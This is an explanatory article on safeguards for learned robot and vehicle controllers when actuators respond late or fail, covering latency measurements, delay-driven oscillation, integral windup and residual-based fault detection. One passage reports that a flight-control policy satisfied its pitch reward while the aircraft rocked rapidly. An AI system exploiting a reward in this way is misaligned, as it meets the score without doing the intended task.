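# Safeguards for learned controllers when the machine responds late or not at all

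## What happens between a command and the machine's response?

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a physical machine and gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by an engineer. In a repeating loop, sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, a learned function called the policy turns the measurements into an action, and an actuator (a motor, a brake, a thruster) turns the action into force or motion. Each pass through the loop is called a control step. A controller that runs 50 steps a second has 20 ms for each.

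Many policies come from reinforcement learning. The policy tries actions, often in a simulator. A reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network to choose high-scoring actions more often. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) points out that standard algorithms of this kind assume that the policy observes the present state instantly and chooses without delay, and that the machine executes the choice at once.

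Physical machines respond to commands late, and sometimes not at all. Cameras and networks take time, messages get lost, and motors take a moment to start and occasionally fail permanently. A policy that assumes its earlier commands took effect can repeat a correction that is already on its way or rely on a brake that no longer works. Which safeguard helps depends on where the delay or failure occurs.

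### One command from camera to wheel

In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026) describe a small car that costs about 235 dollars. Its camera sends images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, where a neural network chooses steering and speed. The command travels back over Wi-Fi to a microcontroller that drives the motors. The team timed 528 camera frames through every stage of this process while the network was driving.

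| Stage | Median (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera capture to arrival at the computer | 27.4 | 30.6 |
| Unpacking the image | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Waiting until the policy next runs | 13.0 | 26.3 |
| Policy computes its action | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Command travels back to the car | 3.4 | 65.6 |
| Microcontroller sets the motor's drive signal | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Whole chain | 59.5 | 118.7 |

(The rows do not add up exactly, because each median comes from its own set of values.)

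The neural network accounts for about 4% of the total time. Waiting takes five times as long as computing because the policy runs ten times a second and each new image must wait for the next run. The median delay on the return trip is small, but its tail is by far the worst. The slowest command took 234.6 ms to reach the car, and the slowest complete pass took 308.1 ms.

These steps end with an electrical signal, before the car moves. In the recorded starts, the wheels took about half a second to reach 90% of the commanded speed. One of the eleven starts came roughly a second late, which Couto and colleagues attribute to static friction. On this car, the mechanical response takes several times longer than the sensing, computing and radio transmission combined.

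Delays add up along a single path through the loop, but a machine has several sensors whose delays run in parallel. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured these delays on a two-armed robot whose policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. An image was about 50 ms old when the computer received it (a 17.7 ms error in the camera's own timestamp plus 32.8 ms of readout), while a joint angle was 26.4 ms old, so the policy works from an image and joint angles from different moments. The model then took 61.6 ms, and the arm followed its command after another 15.3 ms. The total delay from light entering the camera to motion was at least 127 ms, excluding preprocessing, network transfers and queues.

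Simulators omit most of this delay unless someone adds it. *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) reports that one feedback loop took 2.04 ms in simulation and 71.01 ms on the physical robot, where the camera took 62 ms and the network's computation under 2 ms. Ordinary software can add as much delay as hardware. In *RIO* (2026), which introduces a software framework for robots, the same model on the same type of arm took 130.3 ms from observation to action under that framework and 581.2 ms under LeRobot, a widely used alternative. The comparison comes from the faster framework's own developers, but a 450 ms gap is hard to attribute to favourable settings.

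Published "end-to-end" latencies need some care because they don't all cover the same interval. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a total of roughly 40 ms, made up of 30 ms of sensor delay, 5 ms of processing and 5 ms of inference. This total excludes the time the arm takes to respond. *Phone2Act* (2026), which describes a system for steering a robot arm by moving a smartphone, used high-speed video to measure a delay of 350 to 440 ms between hand movement and visible arm movement. It attributes most of that delay to the arm's inertia and to the smoothing that the manufacturer builds in for safety.

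### Commanded, received, applied, and what moved

The word "action" can refer to four quantities. The commanded action is what the controller sent. The received action is what reached the actuator's electronics, which may be an older command or nothing. The applied action is the force, torque or thrust the actuator produced. The resulting motion depends on the applied action and on everything else that affects how the machine moves, such as load, friction, a slope or a hand in the way.

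Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish most of the stages between command and response for a robot hand with 16 joints in *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*. Their policy's output becomes an intended target angle for each joint, the command channel passes on a delivered target, and the sensors report a measured angle. The faults they inject change only the step from intended to delivered target. They say this approximates faulty commands rather than broken motors. The same applies to their tests on a physical hand, where software produced the faults.

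Evidence about one stage between a command and the machine's response does not establish what happened at another. A network acknowledgement proves that a command arrived, but the motor may still have no power. A wheel sensor measures motion, but a wheel may be stationary because the motor is dead or because a kerb is blocking it. Sometimes there is no evidence at all. The steering servo on Couto and colleagues' car returns no signal, so the computer has only the commanded steering angle and must estimate the actual one.

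### Late, irregular, lost and slow

A fixed delay holds up every message by the same amount, so a command always arrives intact but, say, 40 ms late. With jitter, the delay varies from one message to the next. Wikman and colleagues recorded Wi-Fi delays in a university library and an office and found that they were correlated over time. When a network or computer is congested, one long delay tends to follow another, so a controller that can tolerate one late message may face ten in a row. Jitter can also make several measurements arrive together, or an old one arrive after a newer one, as *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) describes.

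Delays to outgoing commands pose a further difficulty. A controller can work out a measurement's age from its timestamp, but nothing on board can measure a command's delay when the policy chooses the command, because the delay hasn't happened yet.

When a packet is lost, the message never arrives, and the outcome depends on what the receiver does in the meantime. Many receivers keep the last command, so a joint under position control stands still, while a car under speed control keeps driving. Data can also go missing for reasons other than the network. The miniature car recorded 20 to 25% fewer images than its nominal rate implies, with gaps of up to 1.04 s, although only about 1% of command acknowledgements were lost on the same radio. Most of the shortfall came from how the computer selected frames.

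Dead time and sluggish response both look like "the machine is slow", and they are different things. During dead time nothing happens at all, and then the response begins. (Control engineers often use the term for action delay in general.) A sluggish actuator starts immediately but needs time to get there. In the simplest model it closes a fixed fraction g of the remaining gap at every step:

x_(t+1) = x_t + g · (u − x_t)

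where u is the commanded value and x the value reached so far. With g = 0.2 the actuator covers 20% of the distance in the first step and about 89% after ten. Real machines are less tidy. This model predicts the same rise time for every target speed, whereas the miniature car in a bench test took 0.43 s to get to 90% of 0.10 m/s, 0.98 s for 0.15 m/s and 1.58 s for 0.05 m/s.

A rate limit caps how fast the machine can change its output, so large commands take longer to complete than small ones. A steering motor limited to 30 degrees a second finishes a 3-degree correction in a tenth of a second but needs a second for a 30-degree emergency swerve. Tests that use only gentle manoeuvres will therefore not reveal the limit.

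### Dead, stuck and weakened actuators

An actuator fault is a lasting loss of response, but in the first moments it can be indistinguishable from a delay, which passes with time. For example, when static friction held the miniature car still for a second, the car behaved as it would have if its motors had failed.

Stolte (2021), in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, surveyed 172 publications on road vehicles that keep driving with damaged brakes, motors, steering or tyres. Much of that literature describes an actuator fault with one line:

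applied = ε × commanded + offset

Here ε is an effectiveness between 0 and 1, and the offset is whatever the actuator produces regardless of the command.

| Condition | ε | Offset | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 0 | Output follows the command |
| Weakened | between 0 and 1 | 0 | Output follows, but falls short |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | No output |
| Stuck | 0 | constant | Same output whatever the command |
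| Constant extra output | 1 | constant | Output follows, with an unwanted amount on top |

The faults in the last two rows are often both called "stuck". In the survey, a stuck actuator ignores its commands. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) simulates a floating robot with eight thrusters and calls a thruster "stuck-on" when a jammed valve adds constant thrust but the thruster still obeys commands. The policy keeps some control over such a thruster, so a success rate against "stuck" faults means little unless the reader knows which kind the experiment used. It also matters whether an actuator is stuck or dead. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), on heavy wheeled robots, distinguishes a stuck valve from one without any control signal. In both cases the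 output no longer varies with the command, but the stuck valve keeps pushing.

The formula also doesn't show how a failed part behaves under load. *FT-WBC* (2026), which studies legged robots that also handle objects, models a locked joint by confining its position command to within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of a fixed point, and a weakened motor by multiplying its torque by a factor that can go down to zero. A locked knee still supports the robot, while a knee with zero torque folds. Similarly, Stolte notes that when a car's steering motor fails, the wheel does not stay at its last angle because the forces between tyre and road turn it.

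A few faults affect the timing of a response rather than its strength. The survey lists a reduced steering rate among its categories. The fault that Deng and colleagues call reduced command gain has the same form as the sluggish actuator above, so a joint with this fault still reaches its target if the target stays constant for long enough, unless the gain is zero. This fault slows the joint, whereas the weakened motor in *FT-WBC* permanently has less torque. There is little research on faults that come and go, such as those caused by a loose connector, and Stolte found that most studies assume a constant fault.

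### What delay does to the policy's information

Two formulas describe the timing problem. The survey by Alves Neto (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, sets them out. Let s_t be the true state of the machine at step t, o_t the observation that the policy receives, a_t the action it chooses, and d the delay in steps. With an observation delay,

o_t = s_(t−d)

so the policy receives the state from d steps ago. With an action delay,

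s_(t+1) ~ P( · | s_t, a_(t−d) )

which means that chance draws the next state from probabilities that depend on the present state and on the action chosen d steps ago. The action chosen now has no influence yet.

Wikman and colleagues convert the delay from milliseconds to d, a whole number of steps, by adding the times for observing, computing and applying and rounding up. The miniature car decides ten times a second, so each step lasts 100 ms. Its median pass of 59.5 ms therefore counts as one step, its 95th percentile as two and its slowest pass as four.

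If a full-sized car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with 50 control steps a second, each step lasts 20 ms and a total delay of 100 ms equals five steps (d = 5). If 60 ms of the delay come before the decision and 40 ms after it, the policy decides on a picture that is three steps old. By the time the brakes respond, the picture is five steps old and the car has travelled 1.5 m. Any other split of the 100 ms gives the same distance, which is why theorists usually treat the two delays as one. The miniature car, at 0.15 m/s, travels 1.5 cm in the same time, so it is hard to judge the danger of a delay without knowing the speed.

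Most of reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A ball in flight has this property if the state includes both its position and its velocity.

When observations arrive late, the latest one no longer contains everything the policy needs to choose a command. Suppose two cars have identical latest observations, both five steps old, but one car has been braking since then and the other has not. They are now moving at different speeds and need different commands, yet the policy receives the same input for both. Action delay causes the same problem even when the observation is current, because the car's next movement depends on a command already sent, which the observation does not show. In both cases, the policy is missing the list of actions sent but not yet reflected in the observations.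 Adding that list to the policy's input gives the augmented state, which *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows is the same for both kinds of delay. If the delay is random or commands can be lost, however, the controller knows which commands it sent but not which ones the machine carried out.

How much a delay hurts performance depends on how well the policy can predict the machine's state when its action takes effect. A pendulum balanced upright can fall during the delay, whereas a chess position stays the same until the player moves. Wikman and colleagues argue that delay would in theory do no harm if the machine were perfectly predictable, even if it kept moving, because the policy could compute that future state. Their counterexample is a fair coin that someone flips at every step, with a reward for naming the face that is up. The best policy is always right without delay, but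 with a delay of one step it has to guess the next flip and is right only half the time on average, however much it is trained.

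## Why does a late response make a learned controller unsafe?

When a machine responds late, the error has changed by the time the controller's correction takes effect. The controller keeps pushing after the machine has reached its target and then reverses too late, so the machine swings back and forth. Whether the swings die out or grow depends on how strongly the controller corrects and how old its information is. This holds for any controller, but the usual way of training a learned controller makes the problem worse.

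### A robot arm that corrects too late

Suppose a robot arm is x centimetres from its target, and a controller moves it towards the target at a speed proportional to that distance. If the controller's measurement of the distance is d seconds old, the arm obeys

x'(t) = −K · x(t − d)

Here x'(t) is the rate at which the distance changes at time t, and x(t − d) is what the distance was d seconds earlier. The gain K sets how strongly the controller corrects. With K = 5 per second, a measured error of 10 cm produces a speed of 50 cm/s.

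Without delay, the arm slows down as it approaches the target. If it starts 10 cm away, it has 3.7 cm left after 0.2 s and 0.5 cm after 0.6 s, and it never passes the target.

With a delay of 200 ms, every measurement the controller uses in the first 0.2 s is still 10 cm, so the arm keeps moving at 50 cm/s and reaches the target after 0.2 s at full speed. The measurements begin to shrink only then, and the arm stops 5 cm beyond the target. The return swing overshoots by 2.4 cm, and each later swing is a little less than half the one before, so the arm eventually settles.

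With a delay of 400 ms, the arm passes the target at full speed after 0.2 s and is already 10 cm beyond it when the measurements start to change. It stops 15 cm past the target, then swings back to 21 cm on the other side. The swings keep growing until the arm hits something or its motor reaches a limit.

| Delay (K = 5 per second) | K · d | Behaviour of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 74 ms | up to 1/e (0.37) | Approaches the target without overshooting |
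| 74 to 314 ms | 1/e to π/2 (1.57) | Overshoots and swings, less each time |
| Above 314 ms | above π/2 | Swings further each time |

### Where the two limits come from

To find the first limit, try a solution that shrinks or grows at a constant rate λ, that is x(t) = e^(λt). Putting it into the equation gives λ = −K · e^(−λd). Multiplying both sides by d and writing z for λd turns this into

z · e^z = −K · d

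For real z, the left side never falls below −1/e, which it reaches at z = −1. As long as K · d is at most 1/e, some real z solves the equation and the error can shrink steadily. Above 1/e, only complex numbers solve it, and these describe oscillations. For K = 5 per second, the limit on d is therefore 74 ms.

At the second limit, an oscillation neither shrinks nor grows. Substituting λ = iω, a pure oscillation with angular frequency ω, into the equation gives ω = K and, at the smallest possible delay, ωd = π/2, so K · d = π/2. A full cycle is 2π, so this delay is a quarter of a cycle. As the arm swings through the target, the controller is using a measurement from when the arm was furthest away, so it commands the highest speed when it should command none.

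Only the product of K and d matters, so a controller that corrects twice as strongly tolerates half the delay. The exact limits apply only to this simple arm. A real machine also has inertia and motors that respond slowly, which use up some of the margin even when no message is late.

### What a policy learns when nothing is late

An engineer who tunes a controller by hand can lower the gain K when the machine responds slowly. Reinforcement learning has no such number to set, and in a simulator without delay, stronger corrections score better because they remove the error sooner with no downside.

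In a simulator that moves in control steps, if the arm's reward depends only on its distance to the target, the best policy removes the whole error in a single step. Suppose that policy then runs on an arm where each measurement is one step old. The arm starts 10 cm from the target, reaches it, and then applies the full correction a second time because the measurement still reads 10 cm. It ends up 10 cm on the other side and keeps swinging between the two positions without settling. With a delay of two steps, it overshoots by 20 cm, then 40, then 70. A one-step delay is small, since even the median pass from camera to motor signal counts as one step on the miniature car described earlier.

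Real reward functions usually discourage violent motion, with mixed success. In *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Neumark (2025) trained policies in simulation to control the pitch (the angle of the nose) of a Cessna Citation II business jet. A policy could satisfy a reward based on pitch angle while the aircraft rocked rapidly, because the angle barely changed. Neumark therefore gave the worst possible reward whenever the aircraft rotated faster than 10 degrees a second. Even so, eight of his ten policies without memory learned to move the elevator (the tail surface that controls pitch) rapidly back and forth.

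Designers sometimes leave slow responses out of the simulator deliberately. Neumark left out the elevator's rate limit because policies trained with it performed poorly. His algorithm explores by trying very different actions from one step to the next, and an elevator with a realistic rate limit cannot follow them. Adding delay to training naively often leads to slow learning, oscillation and unsafe exploration, according to Alves Neto. Delay-aware methods try to solve these problems.

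Delay can also give the policy inputs that did not occur in training. In an undelayed simulator, the speed starts to fall as soon as the policy commands hard braking. On the real car, the measured speed may stay constant for several steps after the command. If the policy's input includes its last command, the combination of hard braking and constant speed is new, and nothing in training determined what the network should output. If the input contains only the speed, each measurement looks normal, but the policy outputs the right command for an earlier state of the car. In both cases, the wrong command can carry the machine into states that did not occur in training, where the policy's next command is even less reliable.

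### When pushing harder makes things worse

So far the response has been late but it has come. If it doesn't come at all, some controllers push harder and harder.

Many conventional controllers add up the error over time, so their command grows the longer the error lasts. This integral action is useful against a steady load such as a slope. Suppose a speed controller opens the throttle by 5 percentage points a second for every metre per second that the vehicle is too slow. If the vehicle is 2 m/s too slow and the throttle does not respond for four seconds, the command rises by 40 points. When the throttle works again, the whole increase takes effect at once. The controller removes those 40 points only while the vehicle is too fast, for instance by 2 m/s for four seconds. Engineers call this integral windup and commonly prevent it by stopping the sum when the actuator reaches its limit.

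A policy without memory has no such sum, so its output stays the same as long as its input does. But it can still wind up if that output is a change to the previous command rather than a new command. For example, suppose a policy shifts an arm's target position by up to 2 mm at each step, 50 times a second. If the arm doesn't move for half a second, the target can run 5 cm ahead of it, and the arm lunges when it comes free. Two earlier learned controllers for the Citation, which Neumark builds on, used this kind of output.

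Commands can also escalate because the error grows. When a legged robot's knee fails to respond, the robot tips further, and a policy that commands more torque at larger tilts will increase the torque it commands from the unresponsive joint and all the others.

A policy with memory can learn its own version of integral action. If every actuator worked during training, a lasting error always had some other cause, such as wind or a heavy load, and a stronger command was usually the right response. Neumark's policy with memory behaved somewhat like this in one test, where it aggressively corrected for a constant pitch sensor offset that it had no means of detecting. Because the test involved a misleading sensor rather than a dead actuator, it is only weak evidence of what such a policy would do when its commands have no effect.

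### What delay costs in experiments

The harm from delay depends heavily on the machine, and most measurements of it come from simulation. An early and influential set comes from *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which lists delay among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. The team built simulated tasks to study these obstacles: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with two-legged, four-legged and humanoid bodies. They trained two leading algorithms for 30,000 attempts on each task, with five repetitions. Delaying actions or observations by up to 20 steps had similar effects, in line with the theory that treats the two delays as equivalent, while delaying the reward mattered less. When the team combined several obstacles in one task, both algorithms failed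 quickly even at mild settings. The delay was present during training, so these tests measure how much it harms a policy that had a chance to adapt to it.

Tan and colleagues (2018) measured the latency of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, and built it into the simulator where they trained its gaits. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still uses a technique from that work. The simulator stores past measurements with their times and interpolates between them, so it can reproduce a delay shorter than one control step.

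#### An aircraft that tolerates most delays

Neumark compared a hand-tuned conventional controller with two learned policies, one without memory and one with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next. He trained both policies on a simplified model of the aircraft in which the elevator lagged slightly behind its commands but there were no other delays. He then tested them with delays close to those of the real aircraft: 90 ms for the pitch angle, 15 ms for the rate of rotation and one 10 ms step for the command.

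These delays had little effect on tracking. When the controllers had to follow a sudden change in the target angle, the average tracking error rose from 8.1% to 10.3% for the policy without memory and from 7.1% to 8.8% for the LSTM. Neumark explains that the pitch angle, which arrives late, changes slowly. The rotation rate changes quickly, but it arrives almost on time. A seemingly long delay may therefore be harmless if it affects a slowly changing quantity.

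He then increased the command delay from 10 to 50 ms. The LSTM policy oscillated for about four seconds and settled. The policy without memory kept oscillating, and its elevator commands changed by an average of 27 degrees a second, up from about 2. Its tracking error, which measures how well the aircraft held its angle, rose only from 10.3% to 10.8%, so that figure alone would not have revealed the constant elevator motion, which causes vibration and wear. In a more detailed model of the aircraft, this policy's oscillations died out after about twelve seconds.

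The conventional controller tracked best without delays but became the least stable of the three once Neumark added the standard delays. Lowering its gain made it behave much like the LSTM policy, as expected from the arm example. He concludes that a neural network without memory is not inherently more tolerant of delay than a conventional controller of equal performance. The learned policies did handle a slow elevator much better. When it could move at no more than 20 degrees a second, the conventional controller's error after a sudden change rose to 34%, while the error for both learned policies stayed below 9%.

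These results all come from simulation at a single speed and altitude, without gusts. Neumark also picked one policy of each kind out of ten training runs, about half of which had failed his criteria, so the comparison is between two good policies.

#### Robots that fall over

Legged robots tolerate much less delay than the Citation. Chen and colleagues tested 17 algorithms designed to withstand disturbances and six standard ones. One of their test machines was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose control step lasts 8 ms. When they delayed Hopper's actions by one or two steps, their two strongest algorithms lost about two-thirds of their score. A delay of 8 to 16 ms would hardly be noticeable on the Citation, but it is enough to make Hopper fall, after which it scores no more points.

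They also tested a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with action delays of 20 to 80 ms and counted how often it lasted the full 20 seconds. The two policies with the highest walking scores did so in only about a quarter of the attempts. Those scores came from separate conditions, such as slippery ground and extra weight, and a high score there did not mean that a policy would stay upright when its commands came late. According to the paper's appendix, one method, SPiDR, led in both score and survival, which is hard to reconcile with the main text.

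The method that coped best with delayed execution in the general comparison was trained without delay, but with gravity, the robot's body and motor strength varied by 10% either way. One possible reason is that such a policy cannot rely on one exact response to each command and so corrects less sharply, but Chen and colleagues do not test this.

Large robot models lose performance under added latency too, for reasons that have more to do with their long computing times.

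### Is more delay always worse?

Reducing delay usually makes a machine safer, but there are several exceptions.

Performance doesn't fall steadily as delay rises, even for the simple arm. With a gain of K = 5 per second, the remaining error eventually shrinks almost three times as fast with a delay of 74 ms as with none. The old measurement is larger than the true error, so the arm moves faster than it would with a current one. A higher gain would do the same without any delay, so this is not a reason to add delay.

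A policy can also depend on the lag it trained with. When Neumark removed the elevator's lag, so that it followed commands instantly, the policy without memory began to swing the elevator back and forth. Its commands changed by more than 500 degrees a second on average, compared with about 1 degree a second in the training conditions. Adding the sensor and command delays, still without the lag, reduced the figure to about 200. Neumark's explanation for the oscillation is that this policy receives the elevator's position but not its speed, so it cannot detect that the elevator now responds faster. The LSTM policy stayed smooth throughout. Even replacing a motor with a quicker one therefore needs testing.

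The most important exception in practice is delay that varies, which can leave the controller less certain of the arm's position than a longer constant delay would. Suppose the arm moves towards its target at a constant 20 cm/s and was 10 cm away at the latest measurement. If measurements are always 400 ms old, the controller can work out that the arm has since covered 8 cm and has 2 cm left. If the measurement could be anything from 0 to 200 ms old, the arm has between 6 and 10 cm left, and the controller cannot work out the exact distance. Timestamps solve this for measurements but, as noted earlier, not for outgoing commands.

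Variation in the delay can also destabilise a controller that makes no predictions. Suppose the connection to the earlier arm, with K = 5 per second, stalls for 300 ms when the arm is furthest from the target, at 10 cm. The controller keeps using its last measurement, so the arm travels 15 cm and ends up 5 cm beyond the target. The connection then resumes, but each measurement is now 300 ms old, so the arm slows down and stops only after another 0.2 s, 10 cm beyond the target. If the connection then delivers a current measurement and stalls again, the arm swings just as far in the other direction, and the swings never shrink as long as this pattern repeats.

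The delay in this example averages 210 ms and never exceeds 300 ms. The swings would die out under a steady delay of 300 ms, which is below the 314 ms limit. They grow with stalls of 310 ms, although a steady delay of 310 ms would still be stable. The timing here is the worst possible, and a real network would produce it only by chance, but a designer who checks the average delay against the steady-delay limit can approve an unstable machine. Alves Neto also warns that random delays and lost packets can destabilise a controller designed for ideal timing.

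The experiments above provide little evidence of how much a varying delay matters for learned policies. Neumark kept every delay constant. When Chen and colleagues drew Hopper's action delay at random, they did so once per attempt, so it never changed while the robot was moving. Even with a steady delay, the controller can calculate what its own commands did during those 400 ms but still can't calculate whether someone stepped in front of the arm.

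## How can the system tell that an actuator is not responding?

In most fault detection, the controller predicts how the machine should respond to its commands and compares this with the measured response. Engineers call the difference the residual. If it stays near zero, the actuator is following its commands. A large residual means that something is wrong, but a late message or an obstacle can produce the same residual as a dead motor.

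### Predict, measure and subtract

Suppose a motor is at rest and the controller commands a speed of 1 (the unit doesn't matter). A healthy motor of this type has a time constant of 50 ms, which means that it closes 63% of the remaining gap every 50 ms. Its predicted speed t milliseconds after the command is

predicted speed = 1 − e^(−t/50)

An encoder, a sensor on the motor's shaft, measures the actual speed every 20 ms. The detector subtracts this measurement from the predicted speed and raises an alarm if the difference is above 0.5.

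If the motor is dead, the measured speed stays at zero and the residual equals the predicted speed. It passes 0.5 after about 35 ms (50 × ln 2), and the detector raises the alarm at the next sample, 40 ms after the command.

A threshold of 0.5 misses weaker faults. A motor that reaches only 70% of the commanded speed never produces a residual above 0.3. A threshold of 0.2 would catch it, but sensor noise or a slightly heavier load could then trigger the alarm.

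### Adding up small residuals

The residual of a weakened motor lasts, while noise comes and goes. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, uses this difference. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), which applies the test to attacks on computer-controlled machinery, gives the rule as

S_(k+1) = max(0, S_k + r_k − δ)

Here r_k is the size of the residual at step k, and S is a running sum that starts at zero. The designer sets the allowance δ slightly above the usual residual of a healthy machine, so S keeps falling back to zero while nothing is wrong. The detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold.

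With δ = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, the motor that reaches 70% adds 0.2 to the sum at every step once its speed settles. After three steps, or 60 ms, the sum is 0.6 and the alarm goes off. A single bad reading with a residual of 0.5 adds only 0.4, and the sum falls back over the following steps.

Neural networks can also make the prediction. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) uses them to predict an engine's sensor readings and tunes the cumulative sums on fault-free data. The sums reveal small faults that are hard to see in single samples, but they take longer to do so. *Time Constant* (2024) applies the same test to timing. Its detector measures how long each actuator in an industrial plant takes to switch on or off and adds up the deviations from that actuator's average. This can expose an actuator that still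 responds but has become slower.

### Fast detection or few false alarms

Setting a threshold to detect a failure sooner also makes false alarms more likely. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example in which the average of a series of measurements changes. Detecting the change took 60 samples, and trying to detect it sooner would have caused a false alarm at sample 112.

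In the standard statistical form of the cumulative-sum test, each sample adds the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the measurement if there is a fault, divided by its probability if there is none. For this form, *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound. With a threshold h, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h samples. After a real fault, the sum rises by roughly the same amount per sample, so the detection time grows only in proportion to h. If each sample after a fault adds 1 on average and the detector receives 50 samples a second, the bound gives these figures:

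| Threshold h | Detection time | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 0.1 s | at least 3 s |
| 10 | about 0.2 s | at least 7 minutes |
| 15 | about 0.3 s | at least 18 hours |

Each extra tenth of a second multiplies the guaranteed time between false alarms by about 150, but this bound assumes that the samples are independent and that the designer knows both probabilities. When a robot climbs a slope, every residual is off in the same direction, and the test treats 50 measurements of one slope as 50 separate pieces of evidence. Designers therefore often set the threshold using recorded data. *Time Constant* uses a search to find the threshold that keeps false alarms at or below 2%.

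Even a low probability of a false alarm at each check can produce frequent false alarms when a detector checks many times a second. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) derives a threshold that limits this probability to a chosen value. If that value is 1% and the detector checks 50 times a second, the limit allows an average of one false alarm every two seconds. Testing each of 12 leg motors separately creates 12 times as many opportunities for a false alarm.

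### A dead motor and a late one

Now suppose the motor is healthy, but it starts 40 ms later than the model predicts. The residuals of the two motors are:

| Time since command | Predicted speed | Residual, dead motor | Residual, healthy motor 40 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 40 ms | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 60 ms | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 80 ms | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 100 ms | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

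Both motors trigger the alarm at the 40 ms sample. Up to then, their measurements are identical, so no detector that receives only these measurements could tell the motors apart.

*Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) separates the detection delay (the time to establish that something is wrong) from the isolation delay (the time to establish which fault it is). In the example, detection takes 40 ms and isolation 60 ms. The isolation delay depends on the longest delay the designer considers possible. If a healthy motor can be up to 200 ms late, one that hasn't moved after 180 ms may still be healthy. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026) notes more generally that delayed observations enlarge the set of states the system may be in, which makes faulty and healthy runs harder to distinguish.

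A fault can sometimes be corrected without identifying its cause. *A Data-driven Adaptive Controller Reconfiguration for Fault Mitigation* (2019) simulates a command delay that grows to half a second and would make the system unstable. The delay can represent either a failing actuator or an attack on the network, and the method adjusts the controller without determining which. This works because the remedy is the same for both. A dead motor and a late one usually need different remedies. Other actuators must take over from a dead motor, while a late one mainly needs a controller that allows more time for a response.

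### Waiting, timestamps and test commands

The simplest way to tell the dead motor from the late one is to wait. With δ = 0.1 and a cumulative-sum threshold of 1.5, the dead motor triggers the alarm at the 80 ms sample, while the sum for the late motor peaks at 1.17 and then falls. However, a car at 15 m/s travels another 60 cm during the extra 40 ms. Waiting works less well when the commands keep changing, because each change produces a new burst of residuals from the late motor. If the next burst comes before the sum has fallen back, the late motor can eventually trigger the alarm even though it is healthy.

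If messages are delayed, timestamps can keep the detector from mistaking the delay for an unresponsive actuator, without making it wait longer. If an encoder reading arrives 40 ms late, the detector can compare it with the prediction for when it was measured, not when it arrived. For a late command, the motor's electronics must report when they received it, so that the detector can start its prediction from then. Both methods need synchronised clocks, and neither covers delays inside the motor, such as those caused by static friction.

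The controller can also send a small test command and measure the response. *Excitation Operator based Fault Separation Applied to a Quadrotor UAV* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this method on a quadrotor drone to distinguish a motor that has lost thrust from one that has slowed because its coils have aged. The paper models each motor as an effectiveness λ (the ε of the earlier fault formula) followed by two identical lags, each with time constant T.

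Under a constant command, the lags stop mattering once the thrust has settled, so the measured thrust divided by the commanded thrust gives λ. To find T, they add an oscillation to the command. In this model, the motor multiplies the size of an oscillation with angular frequency ω by

λ / (1 + (ωT)²)

At 20 radians per second, or about three cycles per second, a healthy motor with a time constant T of 50 ms passes on half of the oscillation's power. If ageing has doubled T to 100 ms, the motor passes on only a fifth. Pure dead time would delay the oscillation without changing its size, so this kind of test could in principle identify dead time too.

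A test command must not endanger the machine. While one rotor runs the test, the other three have to carry the rest of the drone's weight and keep it on its path. Zhou and colleagues calculate the permitted range of the test signal from these requirements, and they give up control of the drone's heading during the test. Their constant test signal is a quarter of the total thrust the drone needs, which is roughly what the rotor would supply anyway. They report that the method worked in simulation and in flight. On machines with more friction, a weak test command can make a healthy motor look faulty, because the motor won't move if the command is too weak to overcome static friction.

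### When something is in the way

When a wheel isn't moving, the motor's current can show whether an obstacle such as a kerb is blocking it or the motor has no power. An electric motor that has power but cannot turn draws a large current, while a motor without power draws none. Waiting longer doesn't help when the wheel is blocked, because it still won't move.

| Cause | Measured speed | Motor current |
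|---|---|---|
| No power | Zero | None |
| Late command | Zero, then normal | None, then normal |
| Obstacle | Zero | High |
| Seized bearing | Zero | High |
| Lost propeller | Normal or higher | Low |

An obstacle and a seized bearing look the same in both measurements. Briefly reversing the motor can tell them apart, because a vehicle can usually back away from a kerb, whereas a seized bearing prevents movement in both directions. A robot hand's fingers stop short of their commanded angles whenever they grip something solid, so a detector that uses only joint angles would report a fault with every successful grasp.

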